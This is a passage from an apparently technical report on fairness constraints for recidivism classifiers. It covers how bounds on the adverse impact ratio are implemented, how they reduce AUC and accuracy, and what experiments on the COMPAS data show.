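Fairlearn, an open-source Python toolkit, implements the reductions approach with a setting called ratio_bound. This setting compares each group's rate with the overall rate, not with the other group's rate, so it is not a bound on the adverse impact ratio. According to the toolkit's user guide, *Mitigation*, a setting of 0.9 requires each group's rate to be at least 90% of the overall rate and the overall rate to be at least 90% of each group's rate.

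With a setting of r, one group's rate can therefore be r times the overall rate and another's can be the overall rate divided by r. The ratio between the two is r², so a setting of 0.8 guarantees a ratio of only 0.64. With two groups, the exact minimum depends on their sizes. In the COMPAS file it is 0.67, which is hardly better than COMPAS's own ratio of 0.63. To guarantee a ratio of 0.8 for groups of any size, the developer needs a setting of √0.8, or about 0.894.

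The same issue affects limits on the difference between rates. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on fairness methods, warns that the grid search version in the AIF360 toolkit can let two groups' rates differ by up to twice the limit.

Developers can get two other details wrong without seeing an error message. The constraint applies to the rate of predictions coded as 1, so a developer who wants to constrain favourable rates must code not reoffending as 1. If the developer sets no bound, Fairlearn limits the difference between each group's rate and the overall rate to 0.01, which is far stricter than a ratio of 0.8.

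### Random mixtures and single models

A random mixture picks one of its models by chance each time it classifies someone. This helps with training because the mixture's rates are averages of its models' rates. Suppose one model has favourable rates of 0.44 and 0.62 for two groups, a ratio of 0.71, and another has 0.52 and 0.58, a ratio of 0.90. Using each for half the cases gives average rates of 0.48 and 0.60, a ratio of exactly 0.8. There may be no single model with those rates and an equally low error. Cotter and colleagues note that without mixtures, Lagrangian training of a non-convex model may swing between solutions and never settle.

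Mixtures are hard to defend in criminal justice because two defendants with identical records could receive different labels by chance, and half of all defendants would face a model with a ratio of 0.71. Cotter and colleagues reduce the arbitrariness with a linear program that limits the mixture to at most one more model than there are active constraints. If only the ratio bound is active, two models are enough.

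Mixtures also complicate the measurement of AUC. The reductions approach combines yes-or-no classifiers, so a two-model mixture's only score is its probability of flagging a person, which takes at most four values. Having so few values tends to lower the AUC, as does computing it from the flags themselves. The developer could average the underlying models' scores instead, but applying a threshold to the average creates a new classifier, whose adverse impact ratio must be checked separately.

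Developers usually obtain a single model by grid search. They train one model for each of many values of λ and keep the most accurate one that meets the bound. *FIFA* (2022) notes that this also suits large models, since exponentiated gradient must store every model it trains. Grid search provides no guarantee beyond what the developer measures after training, and it becomes impractical with many groups. But according to Cotter and colleagues, Agarwal and colleagues found that the single models from grid search generally did as well on test data as the mixtures.

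### Hard constraints on a smoothed step

Khatti and colleagues train a single model and impose the ratio bound as a hard constraint, which the solver must satisfy, on a surrogate that closely follows the real count. The count depends on a step function, which is 0 below the threshold and 1 above it. They replace it with a smooth curve that rises from near 0 to near 1 around the threshold, and they multiply the distance from the threshold by a scaling factor to make the curve steeper. If B and W are the groups' average surrogate values for the favourable outcome, the constraints are:

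r × W − B ≤ 0 and r × B − W ≤ 0

The classifier is trained with sequential quadratic programming. At each step, the method approximates the loss by a quadratic function and the constraints by linear functions, then solves this simpler problem to find the next update. Because the original problem is non-convex, the method may stop at a solution that is not the best.

A theorem in the paper connects the surrogate to the real rates. It states that if every person's surrogate value is within m of either 0 or 1, and the groups' average surrogate values differ by at most g, then the groups' real rates differ by at most g + m.

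This is not quite right. Suppose that everyone in one group has a surrogate value of 0.6 and everyone in the other has 0.4. Then g is 0.2 and m is 0.4, so the theorem allows a real difference of at most 0.6. But the whole of one group is above the threshold and none of the other is, so the real difference is 1. The proof loses a factor of 2 when it rescales the surrogate. A correct limit is:

real difference ≤ (g + m) / (1 − m)

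For a small margin the correction hardly matters. With g at 0.10 and m at 0.01, the limit is 0.111 instead of 0.110.

The same reasoning gives a result for the ratio, which the theorem does not cover. A person above the threshold contributes at least 1 − m to the surrogate average, and a person below it contributes at most m. If the surrogate meets the bound, then:

b ≥ r × w − m / (1 − m)

With a bound of 0.8 and a higher favourable rate of 0.65, the real ratio is at least 0.78 if the margin is 0.01 and at least 0.72 if the margin is 0.05.

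A small margin is hard for a recidivism model to meet. With a sigmoid and the scaling factor of 50 that Khatti and colleagues used, a margin of 0.01 requires every predicted probability to be at least 0.09 away from the threshold. Models with an AUC around 0.7 typically put many people closer than that. The real ratio may still be close to the surrogate's, because errors above and below the threshold partly cancel out, but the evidence for this is then the count on the training data, not the theorem.

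Khatti and colleagues ran experiments on the Adult data and a dataset of law students. Without scaling, the models trained with the sigmoid fell far short of the bound, while those trained with the smoothed step nearly met it. With scaling, both matched it closely. Training with the smoothed step was slow, with a run on the Adult data taking an average of 380 minutes on a laptop, compared with 149 minutes with a covariance limit.

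Khatti and colleagues also conclude that the bound barely affects accuracy, but their law school data provide little evidence for this because accuracy had little room to fall. Predicting the more common outcome for everyone would be right 89.1% of the time, and the model's accuracy was 90.1% with a bound of 0.8 and 89.9% with a bound of 0.9.

### Penalties instead of constraints

Many developers use a penalty, which adds a measure of unfairness, multiplied by a fixed weight, to the loss. Training can then trade the original loss against unfairness. This works with standard software because there is no constraint to enforce. But a weight of 3 doesn't correspond to any particular adverse impact ratio, so the developer has to try many weights to find one that gives a ratio of 0.8. Cotter and colleagues argue that a constraint has the same meaning whatever else is in the problem, whereas penalty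 weights can interact when there are several goals.

For a convex problem, such as the one the covariance method solves, the two approaches lead to the same models because every limit corresponds to some penalty weight. For a non-convex problem, some limits may have no corresponding weight. As the weight increases, the best model may jump from an adverse impact ratio of 0.70 to one of 0.85, and no weight will produce the models in between.

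Khatti and colleagues found that on the law school data, a heavier penalty sometimes increased the measured unfairness, whereas tightening a hard constraint always reduced it. The comparison is not entirely even, because they penalized the squared difference between the groups' rates but constrained the ratio. A penalty on the ratio might have followed the target more closely, but it would still have needed tuning.

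### Exact search for small scoring systems

For a tool that adds up whole-number points, a developer can avoid surrogates altogether. In an integer program, the unknowns are the points for each feature, perhaps between −5 and 5, and a variable u for each person that is 1 if the person is unflagged and 0 otherwise. For a threshold of T points and a large constant M, two inequalities connect u to the person's total:

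total ≥ T − M × u and total ≤ T − 1 + M × (1 − u)

The total must be below T when u is 1 and at least T when u is 0. The favourable rates are averages of u, so b ≥ r × w is a linear constraint on the actual counts, as is a limit on the total number flagged. The number of errors is also linear in u.

A solver that runs to completion returns a scoring system that meets the bound exactly on the training data, and proves that no other such system with the permitted points makes fewer errors. If it stops early, it still reports how far from the best its answer could be. But computing time can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Merging people with identical features reduces this time, and many people have identical features in a model that uses only age group, sex, prior offences and type of charge. Maximising AUC is much harder because it requires a variable for every pair of people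 with different outcomes, or at least for every pair of distinct feature combinations.

### Sweeping the bound

To draw a trade-off curve, the developer trains a series of models with different bounds, for example from 0.6 to 1.0 in steps of 0.05. Everything else should stay the same: the training and held-out data, the features, the model type, the comparison groups, the training method and the total share of people flagged.

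Unless the total number of people flagged is fixed, training could meet the bound partly by flagging fewer people. Cotter and colleagues warn of a similar problem with false positive rates. If each group's rate may be up to 125% of the overall rate, training can loosen that limit by raising the overall rate.

Fixing the total also makes the problem simpler. If F is the overall favourable rate and p is the share of Black defendants, the bound becomes a fixed minimum for their favourable rate:

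b ≥ r × F / (p × r + 1 − p)

One problem with a fixed limit then replaces the 80 in the series of Celis and colleagues. For the COMPAS file, where a score of 5 or more flags 47.8% of Black and white defendants together, the targets are:

| Bound | Black flag rate | White flag rate | Flags moved from Black to white defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 57.6% | 33.1% | 0 |
| 0.7 | 55.4% | 36.4% | about 69 |
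| 0.8 | 52.6% | 40.7% | about 160 |
| 0.9 | 50.1% | 44.5% | about 240 |
| 1.0 | 47.8% | 47.8% | about 310 |

The developer can set the overall flag rate by constraining it during training or by moving the threshold afterwards. Cotter and colleagues point out that a constraint can help the model learn to classify well at the intended rate. Moving the threshold after training changes the adverse impact ratio, so the developer must measure it again.

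For each bound, it is sensible to train from several starting points, including the model from the previous bound, and to keep the trained model with the lowest training loss among those that meet the bound. The record for each model should include the bound, the surrogate's ratio if there is one, the real ratio, the total share flagged, the training loss and the AUC computed from scores.

Developers can use this record to spot most failures of optimisation. Any model that meets a bound of 0.9 also meets one of 0.8, so the lowest possible training loss can never fall as the bound rises. If the model trained for 0.9 has a lower loss than the one trained for 0.8, the 0.8 run did not reach the lowest possible loss, and the developer can use the 0.9 model for both bounds. This rule applies only to the quantity that training minimises, so AUC and held-out results can rise and fall from one bound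 to the next even if every run succeeded.

If the bound is below the unconstrained model's ratio, imposing it should leave the training loss unchanged, and a change suggests a problem. If the surrogate meets the bound but the real count does not, the surrogate is too loose and needs more scaling. If the multiplier keeps growing, the bound may be impossible for that type of model to meet. If the ratio swings back and forth, there may be no single model to which training can converge.

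A model can also meet the bound by making the same prediction for nearly everyone. On the Adult data, Khatti and colleagues trained a model under a ratio bound of 0.8 and a second fairness constraint, and counted both as satisfied. The model was right for 69.3% of men and 88.8% of women. Predicting a low income for everyone would have been right for 69.1% and 88.8%, so the model had learned almost nothing. The equivalent in recidivism prediction is a model that flags almost nobody or almost everybody. Fixing the total share of people flagged rules this out.

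## Why AUC falls, and why strict bounds cost more than loose ones

Training under a bound changes how the classifier ranks people by risk, and AUC measures only that ranking. The changes affect both pairs of people from the same group and pairs from different groups. Counting the two kinds of pairs separately shows where the loss in AUC comes from and why it grows faster as the bound gets stricter.

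### Pairs within groups and across groups

With two groups, the pairs of people that AUC compares are of four kinds, and *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) gives the overall AUC as their weighted average:

AUC = s₁₁ × AUC₁₁ + s₂₂ × AUC₂₂ + s₁₂ × AUC₁₂ + s₂₁ × AUC₂₁

The first subscript is the group of the person who reoffended, and the second is the group of the person who did not. AUC₁₂ is the probability that a reoffender from group 1 scores higher than a non-reoffender from group 2, and s₁₂ is the share of such pairs among all pairs. In the smaller COMPAS file, both people are Black in about 36% of pairs and white in 15%. Another 31% match a Black reoffender with a white non-reoffender, and 18% match a white reoffender with a Black non-reoffender. Almost half of the AUC therefore depends on comparisons between the groups.

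A group offset cannot change the order within either group, so it affects only the cross-group pairs. In the earlier AUC example with six invented people, Blue's one reoffender (A, with a score of 9) outscores both Blue non-reoffenders, and both Green reoffenders outscore the Green non-reoffender, so all 2.5 points missing from the total of 9 come from cross-group pairs. Adding 4 to each Green score puts C at 10, D at 8 and F at 5. Every reoffender now outscores every non-reoffender, and the AUC rises from 0.72 to 1. *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) makes the general point that a model can rank people well inside each cluster and still have a poor overall AUC.

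An offset can also lower AUC, and meeting a bound on the adverse impact ratio often requires an offset that lowers it. How much AUC falls depends on how the method reorders pairs of people from different groups. In *Bipartite Ranking Fairness through a Model Agnostic Ordering Adjustment*, Cui, Pan and colleagues (2023) merge the two groups' ranked lists without changing the order within either. In their nine-person example, two different merges each make AUC₁₂ equal to AUC₂₁, but the overall AUC is 0.56 with one and 0.83 with the other.

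### A worked example

This example uses two groups of equal size, with base rates of 0.52 in group 1 and 0.39 in group 2, close to those of Black and white defendants in the COMPAS file. The evidence about each person is a single number, x. In both groups, x is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for non-reoffenders and 0.8 for reoffenders. The score is x for group 2 and x plus an offset for group 1.

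If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the AUC within each group is Φ(0.8/√2), or 0.714, whatever the offset. The cross-group AUCs are:

AUC₁₂ = Φ((0.8 + offset)/√2) and AUC₂₁ = Φ((0.8 − offset)/√2)

With the best offset, people with equal scores have equal risk. Each unit of x raises the log-odds of reoffending by 0.8. Base rates of 0.52 and 0.39 correspond to log-odds of 0.08 and −0.45, which are 0.53 apart, so the best offset is 0.53/0.8, or about 0.66.

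The model flags people whose score exceeds 0.4 plus half the offset, which keeps the total share flagged at about 49%. With the best offset, it leaves 37% of group 1 and 65% of group 2 unflagged, a ratio of 0.57. To raise the ratio, the developer lowers the offset:

| Reoffender from | Non-reoffender from | Share of pairs | AUC with no bound | AUC at ratio 0.8 | AUC at ratio 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
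| Group 1 | Group 1 | 25% | 0.714 | 0.714 | 0.714 |
| Group 2 | Group 2 | 24% | 0.714 | 0.714 | 0.714 |
| Group 1 | Group 2 | 32% | 0.849 | 0.761 | 0.687 |
| Group 2 | Group 1 | 19% | 0.540 | 0.664 | 0.740 |
| Either | Either | 100% | 0.724 | 0.720 | 0.710 |

Lowering the offset makes the model worse at ranking group 1 reoffenders above group 2 non-reoffenders, and better at ranking group 2 reoffenders above group 1 non-reoffenders. The two changes are large but mostly cancel out. Even at a ratio of 1, the average AUC across all cross-group pairs falls only from 0.734 to 0.707. These pairs make up about half the total, so the overall AUC falls by about half as much.

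### Why the first steps are cheap

Repeating the calculation for a series of bounds gives a theoretical trade-off curve:

| Bound | Offset | AUC | Cost of the bound | Added by this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.57 or lower | 0.66 | 0.7243 | 0 | – |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.7243 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.7 | 0.39 | 0.7227 | 0.0017 | 0.0016 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.7195 | 0.0048 | 0.0031 |
| 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.7153 | 0.0090 | 0.0042 |
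| 1.0 | −0.11 | 0.7105 | 0.0139 | 0.0049 |

A bound below 0.57 does not reduce AUC because the unconstrained model already meets it. Above that, each further increase of 0.1 reduces AUC by more than the one before. Raising the bound from 0.9 to 1 reduces AUC about three times as much as raising it from 0.6 to 0.7.

AUC varies smoothly with the offset and is highest at the unconstrained model's offset. A small reduction in the offset swaps the order of some cross-group pairs of a reoffender and a non-reoffender. A swap lowers AUC if the reoffender is from group 1 and raises it if the reoffender is from group 2. At the best offset, these losses and gains are equal, since otherwise a different offset would be better, so the first small reduction barely lowers AUC. At a ratio of 0.8, a further reduction produces 1.44 losses for every gain, and at a ratio of 1 it produces 1.85.

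Near the top of the hill, the cost is roughly proportional to the square of the change in the offset:

cost ≈ 0.021 × (0.66 − offset)²

Halving the change reduces the loss in AUC to about a quarter. The formula gives a loss of 0.0045 for a bound of 0.8 and 0.0125 for a bound of 1, slightly below the exact figures.

The same reasoning applies to accuracy. Chen, Klochkov and Liu (2023), in *Post-Hoc Bias Scoring is Optimal for Fair Classification*, show that changing a person's label reduces expected accuracy by 2p − 1, where p is the probability that the original label was right. Removing the flag from someone with a 52% risk of reoffending lowers the expected number of correct labels by 0.04, while removing it from someone with an 80% risk lowers it by 0.60. Changing the borderline cases first therefore narrows a gap between groups with the least loss of accuracy. A stricter bound requires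 more changes, and once the borderline cases run out, the remaining changes are to labels that were more likely to be right.

Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, prove more generally that the lowest possible error rate is a convex function of the permitted difference between the groups' rates. Each further reduction of the same size in that difference therefore raises the lowest possible error rate by at least as much as the last one. Because their theorem covers error rates and differences, it doesn't guarantee the same shape for AUC plotted against a ratio, though the worked example has it. The theorem also describes the best possible models, and trained models may fall short of the best by different amounts.

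### The same flags can have different AUCs

A developer can meet the bound with less loss of AUC than a constant offset causes. The ratio depends only on who scores above a single threshold, but an offset changes the scores of everyone in group 1, including people far from that threshold. In the worked example, a developer could keep the original scores and give each group its own threshold. The flags would be the same as with the offset, but the AUC of the scores would stay at 0.7243, so meeting the bound would cause no measured loss.

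Some developers need a single ranking that places every flagged person above every unflagged person. They can build one by keeping the original order among the flagged and among the unflagged. By a rough calculation, this lowers AUC by about 0.0004 at a ratio of 0.8 and 0.002 at a ratio of 1, compared with 0.0048 and 0.0139 for the offset.

All three versions make the same errors. Accuracy is 66.3% with no bound, 65.9% at a ratio of 0.8 and 65.3% at a ratio of 1, or about 4 and 11 extra errors per 1,000 people. Anyone reporting the loss in AUC should therefore specify which score the AUC describes, and it helps to include the error rates of the flags. Training under a bound usually changes the feature weights, which shifts scores throughout the range, so the offset is closer to what happens in practice than the rearrangement, which lowers AUC less.

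### Race-specific thresholds and public safety

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, asked which pretrial detention rule does the most good under a fairness constraint. They assume that detaining someone who would otherwise commit a violent crime has a benefit of 1, and that detaining anyone has a cost of c, a number between 0 and 1. The value of a rule is then:

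value = (share of people who are detained and would have reoffended) − c × (share detained)

With no constraint, the best rule detains everyone whose risk is at least c, regardless of race. If the rule must detain equal shares of each group, the best rule still detains people above a threshold, but the threshold generally differs by race. Once the share to detain in a group is fixed, detaining its riskiest members prevents the most crime, because any other choice could be improved by swapping a less risky detainee for a riskier person who was released. The theorem also covers equal false positive rates, with different thresholds and a longer proof. It assumes that risk varies continuously, so no large block of people has exactly the same risk.

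Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML’s impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, extend the result to a bound on the ratio. The thresholds follow from the multiplier λ used in Lagrangian training. If p₁ and p₂ are the groups' shares of the population, group 1 has the lower favourable rate and r is the bound, the most accurate rule flags people whose risk is above:

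- 1/2 + λ/(2p₁) in group 1
- 1/2 − rλ/(2p₂) in group 2

With the COMPAS group sizes, a bound of 0.8 and a λ of 0.1, the thresholds are 58% for Black defendants and 40% for white defendants. For a limit on the difference, the equivalent rule in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) shifts each group's log-odds threshold by a group offset.

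In the worked example, where the total share flagged is fixed, the unconstrained model uses a risk threshold of about 45% for both groups. The thresholds for groups 1 and 2 become 50% and 41% at a ratio of 0.8, and 53% and 38% at a ratio of 1. At either ratio, a person with a 45% risk is flagged in group 2 but not in group 1. Corbett-Davies and colleagues see this as a conflict between equalizing outcomes across groups and holding every individual to the same standard.

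They estimated the trade-off using data on 3,377 Black and white defendants from Broward County. Their logistic regression, which left out race, predicted arrest for a violent crime within two years with an AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.73 for COMPAS's violence score. For each definition of fairness, they chose the thresholds that prevented the most violent crime while detaining 30% of defendants, then averaged the results over 100 random splits into training and test data.

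| Constraint | Detainees who would be released without the constraint | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

A single threshold detained 39% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants, so the release rates were 61% and 82%, a ratio of 0.74. Requiring equal release rates changed the outcome for about 10% of all defendants, about half of whom went from release to detention and half from detention to release.

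The 9% increase in violent crime comes from raising the ratio from 0.74 to 1. With 30% of defendants detained, a bound of 0.8 would close about a quarter of the gap between the two detention rates. By the convexity argument, it should cause no more than a quarter of the increase in violent crime, or about 2%.

These estimates assume that judges follow the algorithm's flags, although they often don't. They also give every violent crime the same weight and every detention the same weight, and they ignore long-term effects, such as the effect of detention on later offending. Because violence is measured by arrests, biased arrest records could make the estimates too high.

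The theory also provides a benchmark for trained models. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, estimate the lowest error rate that any model could reach at each permitted difference between groups, using only people's estimated risks and group labels. They choose a value of λ, compute the thresholds, measure the resulting difference, and adjust λ until the difference matches the target. If a developer's models have much higher error rates than this estimate at the same permitted differences, the cause may be the training method rather than the bound. The comparison requires good risk estimates and applies to error rates, not AUC.

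### Why a race-blind model loses more AUC

The model in the worked example has an offset that depends directly on race, but deployed tools generally have no such offset. Leaving race out hardly affects unconstrained accuracy in Broward County, where Corbett-Davies and colleagues found that adding it to their model did not improve the AUC. The other features already contain most of the relevant information. For example, Black defendants in the county are more likely to have prior arrests, which strongly predict reoffending.

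A race-blind model has no separate offset to reduce, so to meet a bound it must change how it uses features such as prior arrests. Suppose that the evidence x in the worked example comes from two independent, equally informative features, and that the second is typically higher in group 1 for reasons unrelated to reoffending. A model with access to race can use both features fully and subtract the group difference. A race-blind model can only give the second feature less weight, which makes it worse at ranking people within each group:

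| Weight on the second feature | AUC within each group |
|---|---|
| Full | 0.714 |
| Half | 0.704 |
| None | 0.655 |

The AUC loss again grows as the adjustment gets larger. Halving the weight lowers AUC by 0.010, and removing the other half lowers it by another 0.049. Unlike an offset, reducing the weight worsens the ranking of pairs from the same group, where there is no racial gap to correct.

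Lipton and colleagues prove the corresponding result for accuracy. They compare the best rule that uses race in its decisions with a rule that uses race only in training, where both meet the bound and each group's favourable rate is the same under both rules. The race-blind rule is at most as accurate, and it is equally accurate only if the two rules make the same decisions. If the other features completely reveal a person's race, a flexible enough model can reconstruct it and loses no accuracy by not using race directly. They argue that such a model deserves at least as much legal suspicion as one that uses race openly.

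The problem is harder when the features reveal race only partly. Lipton and colleagues simulated 2,000 job applicants whose past hiring depended only on work experience. The women had less experience on average and longer hair. Without a constraint, the model's ratio was 0.26 and its accuracy was 96%. They then applied the covariance method of Zafar and colleagues, which does not use sex when making predictions. The ratio rose to 1.05, in favour of women, but accuracy fell to 74% because the model now gave higher scores for long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience and accepted some long-haired men with much less.

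A similar pattern appeared in real records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme, in which Lipton and colleagues had changed a quarter of the admitted women's labels to rejections. The covariance method changed 43 applicants from admission to rejection, including 5 women whose other features resembled those of male applicants. It could reach a ratio of at most 0.776. Separate thresholds for men and women reached 0.783 with the same accuracy, and nearly 1 when accuracy fell by less than another percentage point.

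Part of the gap in these experiments comes from the covariance method rather than race- or sex-blindness. On a dataset of credit card defaults, the method reduced both the ratio and the accuracy, which a method that found the best blind model would not do. The theorem also assumes the developer knows each person's true risk. A model that uses race may estimate a group's risks badly when there are few records for that group, and lose some of its advantage.

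Later theory confirms that the reordering is a general problem. Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, study predictions whose whole distribution must be the same in both groups, a stricter requirement than a ratio at one threshold. The best prediction keeps the original order within each group if the model may use group membership. Otherwise, it depends on an estimate of each person's group and in general does not keep that order.

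They also found that the best race-blind rule may select someone at a threshold where few people are selected, but reject the same person at a threshold where more are. When this happens, no single score can produce the best decisions at every threshold. This matters for AUC, which averages a single score's performance over all thresholds.

### A lower limit on errors

When base rates differ, the errors that a strict bound forces on a model have a minimum size. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that under equal flag rates:

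error rate in group 1 + error rate in group 2 ≥ difference in base rates

The proof has two steps. First, if a group's flag rate differs from its base rate by some amount, at least that share of the group must be misclassified. Second, if both groups have the same flag rate, the differences between that rate and each group's base rate must add up to at least the difference between the two base rates.

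In the smaller COMPAS file, the base rates of Black and white defendants are 13.2 percentage points apart, so the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 13.2%. At least one group must therefore have an error rate of 6.6% or more. This limit applies to any classifier, whatever its features or training method.

The limit is also far below the error rates of current tools. COMPAS misclassifies about 35% of Black defendants and 33% of white defendants, and these rates add up to 68%. The limit would matter for a nearly perfect predictor, but an ordinary classifier loses accuracy under a bound because of the swapped pairs and changed borderline labels.

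When the flag rates may differ, Zhao and Gordon subtract the permitted difference from the limit. A bound of 0.8 lets the favourable rates differ by up to a fifth of the higher one. If the higher favourable rate is 0.6, the permitted difference is 12 percentage points and the limit falls to 1.2%. If it is above 0.66, there is no limit.

### When a bound need not reduce AUC

Zhao and Gordon's limit is zero when base rates are equal, but a bound can still reduce accuracy. Corbett-Davies and colleagues simulated two groups with the same average risk but different spreads. A larger share of the group with the wider spread had a risk above 30%, so using that threshold for both groups flagged them at different rates. The conflict disappears only if the groups have similar shares of people above the threshold.

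The argument that a bound lowers AUC also assumes that the unconstrained model is the best one available. If it is not, a bound can raise AUC. Suppose the model in the worked example exaggerated the difference between the groups by using an offset of 1.2 instead of 0.66. Its AUC would be 0.719 and its ratio 0.38. A bound of 0.57 would force the offset down to its best value and raise the AUC to 0.724. Even a bound of 0.8 would leave the AUC slightly above 0.719. If a bound raises AUC on held-out data, the developer should check the unconstrained model for poor training, too little data or a formula too simple for the problem.

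## Measured costs on recidivism data

In the worked example, a bound of 0.8 lowered AUC by about 0.005, but the example assumed normally distributed evidence and a model that could adjust for race directly. Experiments on real records test whether the loss stays that small. Researchers have limited different quantities and reported the loss in different units, so most results need conversion before a developer can compare them. Four of the five studies below use ProPublica's data from Broward County. Two of the five date from 2026, and the other three, from 2018 to 2024, are now useful mainly for their methods.

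### Bounding the ratio itself

In 2018, Celis and colleagues ran the most direct test of this trade-off. They used only the Black and white defendants in the COMPAS data and trained classifiers with bounds on the adverse impact ratio from 0.1 to 1, in steps of 0.1. They averaged the results over five random splits of the data, each with 70% for training and 30% for testing. They used race in training, but the finished classifiers did not take it as an input.

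They treat reoffending as the positive class in their introduction, so they probably bounded the ratio of flag rates rather than the ratio of favourable rates. This makes little difference at the usual COMPAS threshold, where 47.8% of defendants are flagged and a ratio of 0.8 between flag rates corresponds to a ratio of 0.82 between favourable rates.

In Celis and colleagues' graph for COMPAS, accuracy falls as the ratio rises, as expected. Their method reached higher ratios than the others they tested, but not very high ones, even when the bound required them. As with the Adult income data, they attribute this to their simple model of the data, Gaussian naive Bayes, which treats every feature as normally distributed and unrelated to the others. The explanation is plausible because counts of prior offences are far from normally distributed. A second experiment supports it. When they bounded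 the ratio of the groups' shares of wrong flags, their method reached at most about 0.80, while a method that moves decision thresholds reached 0.98 on the same data.

If a model trained under a bound of 0.95 reaches a ratio of only 0.85, its accuracy is evidence about a ratio of 0.85. Plotting it at 0.95 on a trade-off curve would understate the accuracy lost by meeting the stricter bound.

Celis and colleagues tabulate the size of the accuracy loss only for the Adult data. The unconstrained model had a ratio of 0.33 and an accuracy of 83%, while models with a ratio of at least 0.8 averaged a ratio of 0.89 and an accuracy of 77%. This six-point loss is large, but the unconstrained model also started much further from the 0.8 bound than COMPAS does.

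### Converting other limits into a ratio

Later experiments mostly limit an error-rate gap or the difference between flag rates. A developer can estimate the ratio that such a limit implies. If two groups have the same error rates, their flag rates differ only because their base rates do:

difference in flag rates = difference in base rates × (share of reoffenders flagged − false positive rate)

If a classifier flags 65% of reoffenders and 35% of everyone else in both groups, the flag rates differ by 0.30 times the difference in base rates. In the smaller COMPAS file, the base rates differ by 0.132, so the flag rates differ by about 0.04. The favourable rates (the shares not flagged) are 49% and 53%, a ratio of 0.93. If both error rates instead differ by 0.05, to the disadvantage of Black defendants, the ratio is about 0.84. COMPAS has gaps of about 0.20 and 0.21 in the two error rates, and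 a ratio of 0.63.

For a classifier this weak, equal error rates therefore produce a ratio well above a bound of 0.8. This would not hold for a much better classifier. As the second factor in the formula approaches 1, the difference in flag rates approaches the full difference in base rates, and the ratio falls toward the perfect predictor's 0.78.

### Matching the groups' ROC curves

*FROC* (Vummintala, Das and Gujar, 2024) limits the gaps in error rates between two groups at every threshold. The method takes a trained model and compares the groups' points on the ROC curve. At each threshold, the gap in false positive rates plus the gap in the shares of reoffenders flagged can be at most ε.

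Where the points are too far apart, the method leaves the group with the lower curve alone and moves the other group's point. If the higher curve passes close enough to the lower group's point, the method moves the other point along that higher curve by changing its group's threshold. Otherwise it moves the point below the curve by replacing some of the model's decisions with random ones. Changing the threshold does not make the model worse at ranking people within the group, but randomising does, so part of the equality comes from making predictions worse for the group that the model predicts better. For example, if that group's AUC is 0.72 and chance replaces the model in 10% of its cases at every threshold, the AUC falls to 0.9 × 0.72 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.698.

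Vummintala and colleagues compared Black defendants with everyone else in the COMPAS data. They graphed AUC loss against ε for a random forest, a neural network and an ensemble of several models. They also graphed disparate impact against ε for the random forest and the ensemble. Across all their datasets, they report a 7–8% improvement in fairness, with accuracy falling by at most 2%.

However, the COMPAS graphs are weak evidence of how the model would perform on new people. The code printed in the paper draws row numbers for a test set but then builds that set from the training rows. If the graphs come from that code, they show how the model performs on people it was trained on. The same code includes race among the inputs, along with a feature based on the COMPAS score, so the results are also weak evidence of how a race-blind model would perform.

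### Limiting the difference in flag rates

In *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, Lin and Booth (2026) considered a developer who has no record of anyone's race. Their method first infers race from other features, which for COMPAS were the decile score, age group, sex and a measure of crime rate. It then removes the part of every feature that inferred race predicts, and fits a logistic regression that penalizes any remaining correlation between predicted risk and inferred race.

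They used 11,750 records, divided them into African and non-African defendants, and averaged five random 70/30 splits. The table gives their results and those of some methods they compared:

| Model | Race in training | Accuracy | Error-rate gap | Difference in flag rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | Not used | 0.681 | 0.242 | 0.171 |
| Constraint on recorded race | Recorded | 0.674 | 0.154 | 0.122 |
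| Lin and Booth's model | Inferred | 0.678 | 0.130 | 0.132 |
| FairRF, original figures | Not used | 0.661 | 0.166 | 0.143 |
| FairRF, rerun | Not used | 0.676 | 0.130 | 0.135 |
| Race-related features removed | Not used | 0.595 | 0.205 | 0.185 |

Their own model lost 0.3 percentage points of accuracy while the difference in flag rates fell from 0.171 to 0.132. That loss is smaller than the one-percentage-point standard deviation of the model's accuracy across the five splits.

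The fall in the difference is harder to interpret. For their own model, Lin and Booth report a substitute measure, the distance between the average outcomes of the inferred groups. They inferred race on COMPAS with an AUC of only 0.62, so each inferred group contains many people of the other race, which tends to shrink this distance. But they inferred race partly from the COMPAS score, which tends to enlarge it by putting people with high scores in the same group. The true difference could therefore be larger or smaller than 0.132.

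The model constrained on recorded race avoids this problem, and it lost 0.7 points of accuracy as the difference fell to 0.122. A developer needs the higher favourable rate to convert this difference into a ratio. If that rate stayed at 0.65, the ratio rose from about 0.74 to 0.81, and if it stayed at 0.80, the ratio rose from about 0.79 to 0.85. In both cases, the experiment covers only a small part of the trade-off curve, around a bound of 0.8.

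The last row of the table shows the effect of a common remedy, removing the features most closely related to race. Accuracy fell by 8.6 points, and the difference in flag rates rose slightly. The remaining features still carried some information about race, but much of the information about reoffending was gone.

Both FairRF rows are for the same method, which uses features related to race instead of race itself. Its inventors reported an accuracy of 66.1%, and Lin and Booth got 67.6% when they reran it. That 1.5-point difference is twice the accuracy lost to the constraint on recorded race, so a developer can't measure the effect of a constraint by subtracting one paper's constrained accuracy from another's unconstrained accuracy.

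### How AUC can hold steady while accuracy falls

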